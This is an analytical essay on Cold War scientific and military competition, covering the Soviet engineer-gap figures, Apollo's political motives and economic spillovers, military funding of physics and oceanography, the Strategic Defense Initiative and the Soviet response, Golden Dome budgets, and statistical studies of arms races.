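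From 1955, officials and journalists who supported more scientific training repeated that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many engineers and applied scientists a year as the United States. In a lecture, Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics, traced the figure to studies by two Soviet émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT. The CIA had secretly helped fund their work. Both men warned readers against comparing the totals. Many Soviet students held full-time jobs and took their degrees by correspondence, in some cases with one instructor for eighty students.

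Kaiser's figures show that the Soviet lead in science and engineering depended heavily on counting part-time and correspondence students. The United States had three times as many full-time students as the Soviet Union, but only four for every three Soviet students when part-time and correspondence students were included. Nearly three-quarters of Soviet students were in science or engineering, compared with a quarter of Americans, which gives the Soviet Union a lead of more than two to one in those fields. If the same shares held among full-time students alone, the two countries were about level.

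Kaiser compares what followed Sputnik to a speculative bubble. After the Second World War, the number of physics doctorates had already grown twice as fast as the number in all fields combined. It then rose rapidly again before starting to collapse around 1970.

### Security or prestige?

Barnhart treats the space race as a prestige race, in which a state responds to a rival's achievements in order to change what others think of it. States buy different things for prestige than for military superiority. A secret weapon can still win a war, but an achievement brings prestige only if people notice it, understand it and believe that few others could have done it. A government's motives should therefore be clearest when it has to choose between something militarily useful and something visible.

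Eisenhower was reluctant to make this choice. He first tried to present American discoveries, such as the radiation belts around the Earth, as proof of leadership in space, but newspapers and the Democrats were unimpressed. He then gave priority to Saturn, a rocket several times more powerful than any Soviet one. Saturn had no use as a missile, and its other military uses were vague. His stated reason was that a big booster was "the only thing that will have major psychological effect".

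After the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked his advisers for a dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that major achievements in space brought prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing. Kennedy said he would have chosen something on Earth, such as taking the salt out of seawater, if it had been equally dramatic.

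In November 1962, Kennedy met privately with James Webb, the head of NASA, who wanted a broad lead in space science and resisted making the Moon landing the agency's top priority. In Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy answers that he is "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviets could justify the expense. He also brought up a $125 million machine at Stanford that he had been told made the United States first in the world, but he could not remember what it was. His advisers reminded him that it was a linear accelerator, used in particle physics.

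The same transcript contains some evidence for the security explanation. Kennedy said that space would not have such a high priority "except for the defense implications". His second reason was that the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system". NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* cites the second remark and concludes that the Apollo Moon programme was a political decision to achieve a political goal. The first remark complicates that reading, but Kennedy never explained what the defence implications were. To speed up spending before Congress voted more money, he would have had to declare that national security required it, and his budget director, David Bell, questioned whether he could.

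By September 1963 public interest in the Moon programme had faded, and Kennedy was looking for a military argument for it. On a tape released by the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library (2011), he tells Webb that the programme looks like a stunt and that its best defence is to put "a national security rather than a prestige label on this". The tape is strong evidence of how he planned to defend the programme before an election, but weaker evidence of why he had started it. The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) cautions that it may have recorded him at his least enthusiastic. Still, the tape is consistent with what McNamara had written in 1961, before Kennedy decided to go to the Moon.

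Kennedy also offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission, first in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal, and again in September 1963. He would have had little reason to share the project if he had expected the Moon rocket to bring military superiority. The United States was spending billions to reach the Moon first, but according to NASA, the Soviet Union had not yet committed itself to a landing in late 1962. The two countries were still competing in space more generally.

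These officials still linked prestige with security. Johnson thought that other countries would side with whichever power they believed was ahead, and American polling gave him some reason to worry. In 1960, 59 per cent of French people surveyed expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science within ten years. Webb suggested to Kennedy that John Glenn's orbital flight had helped the United States in the Cuban missile crisis. On this view, prestige was valuable partly because it would win allies and make threats more credible, but gaining it did not require stronger forces.

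Firms wanted the work too. Webb told Kennedy that the aircraft maker McDonnell, which had engineers coming free from a fighter programme, wanted to spend $25 million a month on the Gemini spacecraft. Webb had allowed it $16 million. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 men instead of 3,900 on the first stage of the Saturn rocket. Both firms pushed for faster spending, but Kennedy had chosen the goal for other reasons, and Webb limited what they could spend.

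### What the Moon programme did for industry

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) tested for spillovers from Apollo in American manufacturing and found only modest economic effects. Spillovers are benefits from research that reach people, firms or countries that did not pay for it. Politicians often cite Apollo as proof that a race with a rival can make a whole economy more inventive, and their argument depends on these spillovers.

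The effect of NASA's money is hard to measure because NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at the relevant technology and might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore took a list of space technologies from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme instead of from NASA. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to identify which industries in which counties had the right skills before the space race began. Then they compared how those industries and others grew between 1947 and 1992.

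The American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) reports that industries with the right skills grew by 35 to 50 per cent more than the others in employment, output and capital. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The favoured firms became larger without becoming more productive, and the effects were not much greater in the 1980s than in the 1960s.

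Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. The usual figure for government spending is 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The 30-cent estimate deserves some caution because the 2023 draft put it at $1.60, close to the estimates it cited for other spending. Neither version found that the space race raised local output more than ordinary public spending or produced local productivity spillovers.

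Kantor's explanation is that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development, so it added little fundamental knowledge that other industries could use. The study covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out NASA's own laboratories, university research, and benefits to services or other countries. The draft also mentions research that found the opposite in Russia, where towns the Soviet government built for space and military science are still unusually productive.

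### Who chose the questions in physics?

Military money dominated American physics well before Sputnik. The historian Paul Forman showed in 1987 that funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from just before the Second World War. Kaiser quotes Forman's figures that defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of the money for basic physics in universities in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. The share rose even though Congress had created the National Science Foundation, a civilian alternative, in 1950.

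Forman argued that military money redirected physics from the search for deeper understanding towards problems that helped make better devices, such as radar components and the forerunners of the laser. In his view, physicists had lost control of their discipline while keeping an "illusion of autonomy".

Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, disagreed in 1990. He held that physicists had kept their own agenda, because they advised the agencies that paid them and won support for a wide range of basic research. He also objected to the idea of distortion, which assumes that physics would have followed some true course without the military, whereas he considered physics to be whatever physicists did in a given period.

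Forman's percentages are less decisive than they look because they count the Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency. The commission was responsible for nuclear weapons, but it also paid for most of the large particle accelerators, which physicists used to discover new particles rapidly. Those discoveries had no evident military use, so they support Kevles. Some careers also support him, such as that of the laser physicist Marlan Scully, who worked on military devices and the foundations of quantum theory at the same time.

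But a physicist can choose freely among the projects on offer even when their range reflects what the sponsor wants. If laser research has ten well-paid posts and another field has one, most students will go into lasers without anyone ordering them to. Forman was mainly concerned with the direction of the whole field, so evidence that particular scientists felt or were free does not refute him.

### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

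Oceanography offers a better test than physics because it had one main sponsor with a clear purpose. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes (2020) asked what difference it made that the US Navy paid for most American research on the sea. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a review also titled *Science on a Mission*, report her short answer that Navy money did affect the content of the science.

The Navy needed to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones. Radio waves and light do not travel far in seawater, so navies search with sound. The speed of sound in water changes with temperature and pressure, so sound bends as it passes between layers and misses some areas, where a submarine can hide. The Navy therefore paid oceanographers to measure the temperature, currents and depth of the oceans. It also needed maps of the seabed to navigate and to place listening equipment.

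Navy funding transformed basic research on deep ocean circulation and plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. Some discoveries were accidental. In 1955 the survey ship *Pioneer* mapped the seabed off the American west coast for the Navy, and scientists persuaded the crew to tow an instrument that measured magnetism. It recorded a pattern of magnetic stripes in the rocks, which later became important evidence that new seabed forms at underwater ridges and spreads outwards.

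The Navy classified the *Pioneer*'s depth measurements but allowed the scientists to publish the magnetic ones, which it did not think had military value. Secrecy about depth also prevented Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp, who mapped the floor of the Atlantic in the 1950s, from publishing detailed contour maps. They instead drew the seabed as a landscape seen from an angle, which showed its mountains and valleys without giving exact depths. Geologists elsewhere could not check the measurements behind these drawings.

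Sea life received much less attention. The Navy paid for *Alvin*, a small submarine that could carry scientists to the deep seabed. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using it to study giant squid, but animals were not a priority for the Navy. Nobody filmed a giant squid in its deep-sea habitat until 2012. In 1977 *Alvin* found hot springs on the Pacific seabed, with giant worms and clams living around them. The expedition had come to study geology and chemistry, and no biologist was on board.

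Some oceanographers objected at the time to the Navy's influence on their field. In the early 1960s Henry Stommel, who had developed a leading theory of deep ocean circulation, and William von Arx led an unsuccessful revolt against the director of the Woods Hole laboratory in Massachusetts. They thought he was letting the Navy's needs decide too much of its research. Yet Stommel had done some of his best theoretical work with Navy support, so his career supports both sides of the argument about physics. The Navy left room for fundamental questions, mostly about water and rock.

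It is harder to say what oceanographers would have studied without Navy money. No other American sponsor offered comparable sums in the 1950s, and without the Navy Aldrich would have had no *Alvin* to ask for. Navy money probably took few resources away from marine biology. It made other parts of oceanography grow much faster, and the Navy then restricted who could see some of the results.

### Eisenhower's two warnings

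Eisenhower gave two warnings about influence in his farewell address on 17 January 1961. In the better-known one, he told Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence" by the military-industrial complex, his term for the combination of large armed forces and a permanent arms industry. He did not call for abolishing it, and said the country needed both. Military spending then made up 9 per cent of the American economy and 52 per cent of the federal budget, according to Isegoria's *The group was elitist, but it was also meritocratic*.

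Eisenhower's second warning was about research. He said that a government contract was becoming "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity" in universities, and that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. He also warned of the opposite danger, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". The first fear is close to the argument Forman made about physics a quarter of a century later. Scientists could have the power described in the second because they can tell a government what a rival may soon be able to build, and few politicians can check their claims.

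The second warning upset some of his science advisers, who had often helped him resist expensive weapons. Eisenhower assured them that he had not meant basic research. Herbert York, the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering, later asked him whom he had meant. York recalled that Eisenhower named Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, and Wernher von Braun, whose team was building Saturn.

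## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet response

On 23 March 1983, twenty-two years after Eisenhower warned that scientists might capture public policy, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to develop a system that could destroy Soviet ballistic missiles before they reached the United States. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan accepted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but hoped that defences would eventually make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), four-fifths of the speech dealt with the need to rearm against the Soviet Union. The project became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars.

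SDI relied on weapons the United States might one day be able to build, and the United States never deployed the shield Reagan described. The case therefore tests whether the prospect of a future capability is enough to make a rival spend.

### What SDI promised and what it cost

The CIA's secret study *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) describes the American plan as of June 1987. Between 1992 and 1995, the United States would deploy ground-based and space-based interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them. It would add more interceptors and better sensors later in the decade, and space-based beam weapons around 2000.

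Beam weapons, which use lasers or streams of particles, were the most ambitious part of the plan. The American Physical Society, a professional body for physicists, appointed a group to assess them that included scientists from weapons laboratories and universities. The group's 1987 report, *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Excimer lasers, which emit pulses of ultraviolet light, had produced about 10 kilojoules in a single pulse and needed at least 100 megajoules, ten thousand times as much.

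The group estimated that scientists would need at least ten years of intensive research just to judge whether beam weapons could work and survive an attack. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union could redesign its missiles, add decoys or attack the lasers in orbit, all of which might be easier and cheaper than the defence. The group did not review collision interceptors in detail, so its findings have little bearing on the first phase of the plan.

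In *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (1987), Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel argued over whether the American Physical Society (APS) study group had been too pessimistic. Gregory Canavan worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which had published his 70-page paper on the subject. *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, in The Scientist, reported that the only technical challenge came from Canavan and Lowell Wood, who both worked on SDI.

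The US government spent $30.4 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative in its first nine years, fiscal 1985 to 1993, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress. The total included $7.9 billion for sensors, $7.4 billion for collision weapons and $5.2 billion for beam weapons. Congress approved an average of 29 per cent less than the administration requested, and the GAO thought that unrealistic budget plans had made the research less efficient.

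This spending outlasted the Soviet Union. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards protection against small missile attacks from anywhere. In May 1993 the defense secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era", but the request for 1994 was $3.8 billion, the same as the previous year's budget. The change of purpose partly supports the domestic-interest explanation. But American intelligence agencies reported a growing threat from shorter-range missiles in other countries, so the new purpose was not necessarily a pretext.

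### The case that SDI strained the Soviet economy

Reagan's admirers often credit SDI with helping to end the Cold War. In the strongest version of their argument, SDI did not need to work, because it threatened to move the competition from large missiles, which the Soviet Union built well, to computers, sensors and software, in which the United States led. On this account, Soviet leaders made concessions because they saw that their economy could not sustain such a contest. *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* introduces Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, as a long-time believer that the programme played some part in the Soviet collapse.

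American intelligence from the time gives this argument some support. In November 1987 the CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* found substantial evidence that Moscow had little confidence that it could compete directly in space-based defences for at least a decade. A full American system might need several million lines of code, while the largest Soviet military programs had a few hundred thousand. A Soviet system would also compete for the microelectronics and modern machinery that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, wanted for civilian industry.

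The CIA also estimated that building enough extra missiles to overwhelm an American defence would cost the Soviet Union about 73 billion rubles over ten years, roughly twice what the agency otherwise expected it to spend on such missiles. It put the cost of a nationwide ground-based defence at about 50 billion rubles, more than all Soviet purchases for strategic defence in the previous decade. It estimated that a broad response using advanced technology could cost well over 100 billion.

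The agency stressed that these figures were cost estimates for possible responses and that it did not know which the Soviet Union would choose. It also estimated that a limited response of some additional missiles, bombers and anti-satellite weapons would cost less than 35 billion rubles and have only a modest effect on the economy. If the economy grew by 2.5 per cent a year, military spending kept its share of output and other military programmes grew by 2 per cent a year, about 40 billion rubles would be available in the 1990s, enough for a limited response but not for a large one without cuts to other programmes.

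The CIA had seen no major new Soviet weapons purchases in response to SDI by late 1987. Soviet planners apparently thought they could wait until the 1991–95 five-year plan. They had put more money into research, but partly by moving it from elsewhere. In 1984 funding for "space defense" research reportedly rose fivefold while total funding for science and technology stayed the same.

### What the Soviet documents show

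Better evidence became available later in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses these papers to reconstruct the Soviet response. Soviet leaders immediately condemned Reagan's speech as an attempt to weaken their ability to retaliate, but the speech had little immediate effect on weapons planning. The commission that oversaw military industry planned about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could link none of their subjects to the American proposal.

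Soviet scientists had already tried to build laser weapons. In 1978 the government ended a large programme because its lasers did not perform well enough to intercept warheads. After Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The American physicists published a similar view in 1987.

The defence ministries nevertheless used SDI to ask for money. On 15 July 1985 the government approved two very large research programmes, D-20 and SK-1000. These were to give the Soviet Union the technical base for a layered missile defence by 1995, in case it decided to build one. Two years later the government approved two more programmes, which aimed to defeat an American defence instead of copying it.

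| Programme | Approved | Purpose | What already existed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Ground-based missile defence | Two systems for Moscow and other key sites, approved in 1978 | The new Moscow system began trial service in 1989 |
| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Space-based defence and anti-satellite weapons | Space laser and interceptor projects begun in 1976 | Work on the laser spacecraft stopped in 1987 |
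| Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction") | August 1987 | Helping missiles get through a defence | Missile modernisation, with some projects from 1984 or earlier | The government kept the measures as contingency plans |
| Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") | Mid-1987 | Attacking American satellites | Two anti-satellite projects from at least 1984 | One weapon entered service in 1991 and left it in 1993 |

Most of the projects in the 1985 package were older than SDI. SK-1000 included the Mir space station and almost every Soviet satellite and space launcher then under development. Podvig suggests that industry bundled the projects to get more reliable access to resources. This supports the domestic-interest explanation, in which the ministries used SDI to justify projects they already wanted. Podvig adds that political leaders who worried about the effects of missile defence had no alternative to offer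 until arms control talks made progress.

The space laser, Skif, shows how quickly a programme could lose support. In 1985 the government ordered industry to fly a mock-up by 1986. After Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, Soviet leaders worried that weapons tests in space would undermine their case against SDI. The state commission removed the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft was launched in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error.

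By then Soviet planners preferred cheap countermeasures. Missiles could burn out sooner, leaving less time to shoot them down, or rotate in flight so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. One design gave each large missile eight second stages instead of one, to multiply the targets early in flight. By Soviet estimates, the whole of Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000.

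A separate Soviet anti-satellite project provides better evidence for the action-reaction explanation. In November 1984, two weeks after the United States tested a fighter-launched anti-satellite missile for the second time, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon. It was responding to an American weapon that was already being tested and was not part of SDI.

Podvig concludes that neither SDI nor the Soviet response to it substantially increased the Soviet military burden. Cost figures for Soviet weapons are very unreliable, so he relied mainly on what the Soviet Union built and tested. Most of the projects in the response package never went beyond research on paper. This is strong evidence against the claim that SDI forced the Soviet Union into ruinous spending, but it does not fully answer the argument that Soviet leaders made concessions because they feared SDI would do so.

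The negotiations offer some evidence against the claim that SDI forced Soviet concessions. At Reykjavik, the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. It dropped its objections to SDI in 1987, after its experts had identified affordable countermeasures, and then signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. If SDI had been forcing concessions, they should have been largest when Soviet leaders feared it most. In November 1987, the CIA was still predicting that Moscow would insist on clear limits on SDI before reducing its long-range weapons. The sequence better fits Podvig's view that SDI delayed agreement. SDI may have made Gorbachev's desire to restrain military spending more urgent, but he also had other reasons to restrain it.

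### The trend in Soviet military spending

Soviet military spending had slowed well before Reagan's speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported an American intelligence estimate that spending grew by 2 per cent a year from 1974 to 1985, half the rate of the previous decade. Becker (1985), in *Sitting on bayonets*, attributed the slowdown at least partly to economic problems. The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, notes that Soviet leaders had capped the growth before Gorbachev took power.

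Soviet military spending then rose faster for a few years. Frances FitzGerald's history of SDI, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2004), cites later CIA estimates of 4.3 per cent annual growth from 1985 to 1987. The increase is weak evidence of a reaction to SDI, because the CIA traced it to earlier decisions and purchases of offensive strategic weapons grew by only 1.4 per cent a year. American military spending was growing by about 8 per cent a year.

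Estimates of Soviet military spending in 1988 differ. FitzGerald wrote that Gorbachev began cutting the military budget that year, while the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* reported a contemporary intelligence estimate that it grew by roughly 3 per cent, twice as fast as the economy. Even if the intelligence estimate is right, spending grew no faster than in the preceding years. Military spending had been a heavy burden on the Soviet economy since long before SDI.

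### The 1984 interceptor test

In 1993 the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* reported another newspaper's allegation that officials had faked a successful missile interception. The Army had tested an interceptor four times in 1983 and 1984, and scientists on the project said the fourth test was rigged to secure money from Congress. Former officials described a wider programme to deceive Moscow, which they said Caspar Weinberger, then defense secretary, had approved. Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny this.

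GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits to influence Soviet views of American missile defences. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the department dropped it before the third. GAO also found that the successful fourth test was genuine. The interceptor found the target with its own infrared sensor and destroyed it by colliding with it.

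The Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect. The GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, but the department had not told Congress about it or about the deception plan. The plan shows that American officials were willing to claim a capability they did not have to influence a rival. It probably had little effect on Soviet spending, since Podvig found that Soviet military and industrial estimates did not specifically address SDI until about 1985.

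### When a rival does not believe in restraint

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme after the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Under a simple action-reaction explanation, the programme should have shrunk, or at least stopped growing.

Disbelief can explain part of the difference. Some people who worked in the Soviet programme later said they had assumed the Americans were secretly continuing theirs. A government that suspects this can keep responding to a programme that no longer exists.

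Soviet physicists could judge SDI's lasers from their own failed experiments, but Soviet officials could not check in the same way that the United States had stopped its biological weapons work. A small laboratory can serve medicine or weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. During the missile gap, the US Air Force had reasoned similarly about Soviet missiles it could not find.

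Disbelief does not fully explain the Soviet biological programme. The institutes that ran it gained from its growth, and Soviet leaders may have welcomed an advantage in a field that the United States had left. In either case, American restraint would not have ended it.

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump has revived the idea of a national missile shield under the name Golden Dome. In April 2026 the White House requested $17.5 billion for it in fiscal 2027. Defense One's *Trump's $18B Golden Dome request bets almost entirely on reconciliation* (2026) reported that less than $400 million of this would come from the regular defence budget. The rest depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority.

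Golden Dome had already received $23 billion through a similar bill in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House seeks $17.5 billion for Golden Dome* (2026). That sum and the $17.5 billion request together exceed what SDI received in nine years, although prices have more than doubled since then. Aerospace America, citing Pentagon documents, puts the 2027 request at $17.9 billion. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Budget Request Is Higher Than It Seems* argues that the true figure is higher, because regular funding for ten related research programmes would rise from about $3.8 billion to $8.7 billion.

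Trump has promised a shield against all missile threats, but Gabe Murphy, a critic quoted by Federal News Network, said the budget contradicted this promise.

In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement that called Golden Dome deeply destabilising and objected to its plans for weapons in space. The statement is weak evidence that either country will spend more, since Soviet leaders condemned SDI at once but took more than two years to approve a programme in response.

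Russia also has countermeasures left over from the 1980s. In 1987 Soviet designers added to their anti-SDI plans a warhead that glides through the atmosphere to avoid missile defences. They tested it in 1990, and Podvig notes that Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as part of its response to planned US missile defences. Russia may now cite the same weapon as an answer to Golden Dome, but its development began almost forty years before Trump announced that plan.

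## What the statistics show about arms races and military research

The cases so far involve great powers and famous weapons, and historians may have studied them because the rivalries were unusually intense. Economists and political scientists have used data on many more countries to test whether states raise military spending when their rivals do, and whether military research money adds to knowledge or displaces other research. Fewer studies measure what science loses when governments keep research secret or scientists in rival countries lose contact.

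### Do states match their rivals?

The usual test estimates a reaction function, an equation that predicts one country's military spending from its rival's. This is a practical version of Richardson's model, and researchers mainly check whether the response to the rival is clearly greater than zero. Richardson ran an early test on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending on both sides grew exponentially, which he took as support for his equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that pressures inside each country, or both sides responding to a third party, could have produced the same growth.

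Economists have since run many such tests, mostly on a few pairs of rivals. Dunne and Smith reviewed this work in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007) and concluded that the strength of a country's reaction is unlikely to stay constant over time. They also warned against studying two rivals in isolation from other countries. Smith later wrote that there is only limited evidence of stable reactions in military spending or capability.

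India and Pakistan are the best example of rivals matching each other's military spending. Their spending between 1962 and 1997 fitted a fairly stable action-reaction pattern, but Smith reports that it seems to have broken down after 1997, around when both countries became nuclear powers. This would fit Jervis's argument that a state able to retaliate with nuclear weapons does not need to match everything its rival adds, but two countries over a few years are too little evidence to confirm it.

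Even the earlier pattern is open to doubt. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith note in *Determining Military Expenditures* (2008) that the apparent arms race between India and Pakistan disappeared when the political scientist Ido Oren accounted for how hostile the two countries were to each other. A border crisis, for example, could lead both governments to spend more in the same year without either reacting to the other's budget. Economists have also applied many models to the military spending of Greece and Turkey, rivals for generations, without finding clear evidence of an arms race.

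Dunne and colleagues then tested whether countries matched their rivals' military spending, using data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. They compared each country's military burden, the share of its economy that goes to the military, with the total military spending of its rivals, allowing for income, population, democracy and war. They estimated that doubling the rivals' spending went with a rise of only about 0.5 per cent in a country's military burden, too small to distinguish from zero. Each step up a five-point scale of conflict went with a much larger rise of about 14 per cent.

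The spending of neighbours and other nearby powers had a clearer effect, whether or not they were hostile. In the 103 countries where this could be tested, a doubling of that spending was associated with a rise of about 9 per cent in the military burden. Two suggested explanations are that governments copy their neighbours' purchases of new equipment and that they respond to the same regional dangers. Prestige would explain such copying about as well as fear of attack would.

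A weak average can hide strong reactions in particular countries, so Dunne and colleagues also estimated a separate response for each of 35 countries with rivals. Eight, including Turkey, Ethiopia and Uganda, spent significantly more when their rivals did. Five, including Pakistan, Iran and Vietnam, spent significantly less. The other 22 showed no significant response. Each estimate uses at most sixteen years of data, so the results for individual countries are uncertain, but they do not support the idea that states in general match their rivals' spending.

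The study is a weaker test of the superpower competition described in earlier sections. Its data begin near the end of the Cold War, and it usually excluded the superpowers from other countries' totals because few states could hope to defend themselves against a superpower with conventional forces.

### Why the estimates are fragile

Military budgets change slowly because soldiers must be paid every year and a shipbuilding contract can last a decade. The best guide to this year's budget is usually last year's. In one of the comparisons by Dunne and colleagues, rivals' spending and the other factors together explained 28 per cent of the variation in military burdens. Adding the previous year's burden raised this to 92 per cent. This leaves little variation for rivals' spending to explain, and a real but gradual reaction to a rival is hard to separate from inertia.

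Shared shocks can cause the opposite error by making two countries appear to match each other's spending. Military burdens in Middle Eastern countries were about 16 per cent higher than expected during the Iraq crises of 1990–91 and 2002–03, and the study included countries that were not directly involved. If Iran and Saudi Arabia both spent more because of Iraq, an analyst looking only at their budgets could mistake this for a race between them.

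Data on military spending are also poor where they matter most. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) examines how other countries respond when the United States unexpectedly raises its military spending, but it covers only thirteen American allies because the author had no figures for Russian military spending before 1990. For the Cold War, the best-known arms race, figures for Soviet spending are therefore largely estimates by the other side's intelligence agencies. According to ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending*, the existing collections have missing values, disagree with one another and use different currencies and methods. In 2025, Barnum and colleagues published a dataset that combines them.

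Such differences can change the answer. An earlier study by Dunne and Perlo-Freeman used another agency's figures and found that rivals' spending had a strong and robust effect. When they and Smith switched to a more consistent source and updated the period covered, the effect shrank and was no longer significant. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan*, a 2008 chapter, reports that earlier researchers found little sign of a clear-cut race between rivals, and links this partly to how they measured spending.

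Researchers also have to choose how many years to allow for a response, which exchange rate to use, and whether to count money, warheads or a share of the economy. Smith warns that someone with this much freedom can keep searching until the data confirm what they already believed. If a test doesn't support the action-reaction explanation, its defenders can always say that the researcher chose the wrong measure.

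Another problem is that governments respond to what they think a rival will do. During the missile gap, American officials reacted to hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Researchers who used the true number of Soviet missiles in a reaction function would have found almost nothing for the United States to react to, and might have counted the American build-up as evidence against the action-reaction explanation. Nearly all these tests use actual spending, so they provide little evidence about capability claims.

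Military spending figures are also a poor test of competition over the quality of weapons, where research matters most. Dunne and Smith acknowledge that economists have concentrated on races in which rivals add more of the same arms, because these are easier to estimate. A state that answers a rival's bombers with a cheap new missile may be reacting strongly while spending less.

These problems weaken the case against the action-reaction explanation, but they do little to support the domestic-interest explanation. We would expect inertia in budgets if services and contractors protect their programmes, but a lasting foreign threat would produce it too. Nioutsikos attributes the stalemate in research on Greece and Turkey to the difficulty of observing motives, which distinguish an arms race from two build-ups that happen to coincide.

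### What happens when rivals arm together

Some researchers avoid the problem of motive by identifying periods in which two rivals both built up their militaries quickly, and studying when such periods occur and how they end. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* examines why arms races happen at all, since they are expensive and two governments that both expect one should prefer to settle their dispute first. It proposes that each side is unsure how strong or determined the other is, and that arming helps to reveal this. Consistent with this explanation, the study found that races were most likely between rivals with a great deal at stake, such as territory, and early in a new leader's time in office.

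Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, examined strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993. They identified arms races without reference to disputes, then looked at what followed. Earlier researchers had started from military disputes and asked whether those preceded by an arms race were more likely to become wars, a method that leaves out every race that prevented a dispute. Gibler and colleagues found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to go to war. A further model, meant to separate the effect of arming from the hostility behind it, gave no evidence that arms races deter conflict.

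More recent results suggest the opposite. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found no rise in conflict in the first few years after a country increased its military spending. A 12 per cent increase, about the average yearly change, was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. The fall was 3.6 per cent in democracies, but the risk rose slightly in autocracies.

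The two studies measure different things. Most of the conflicts in Benmelech and Monteiro's data are civil wars, and their main analysis found no discernible effect of military spending on wars between states. When they compared pairs of countries, they also found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. They found a decline in conflict only when they included indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, and that result is based on 61 conflicts. They also studied spending increases of every kind, whereas Gibler and colleagues studied races between established rivals. A government that spends more may deter rebels but also make war more likely if it is in a race with a hostile neighbour.

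Neither study tests whether one government's spending causes another's. Gibler and colleagues show what tends to follow when two rivals arm at the same time, and their finding would hold even if domestic pressures had started both build-ups.

### Does military research displace private research?

Governments that fund weapons research often promise wider benefits and can point to jet engines, radar, GPS and the internet. But these examples do not show what would have happened without the military money. Experienced engineers are scarce, and if a government hires them to design missiles, private firms may have to give up other projects. Economists call this crowding out. Military money could also crowd in private research, for instance by paying for a laboratory that a firm then uses for civilian products.

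Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research, an effect known as crowding in. They used data on 26 industries in 26 developed countries from 1987 to 2009 and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. In both datasets, they compared private research spending with government funding in the previous year.

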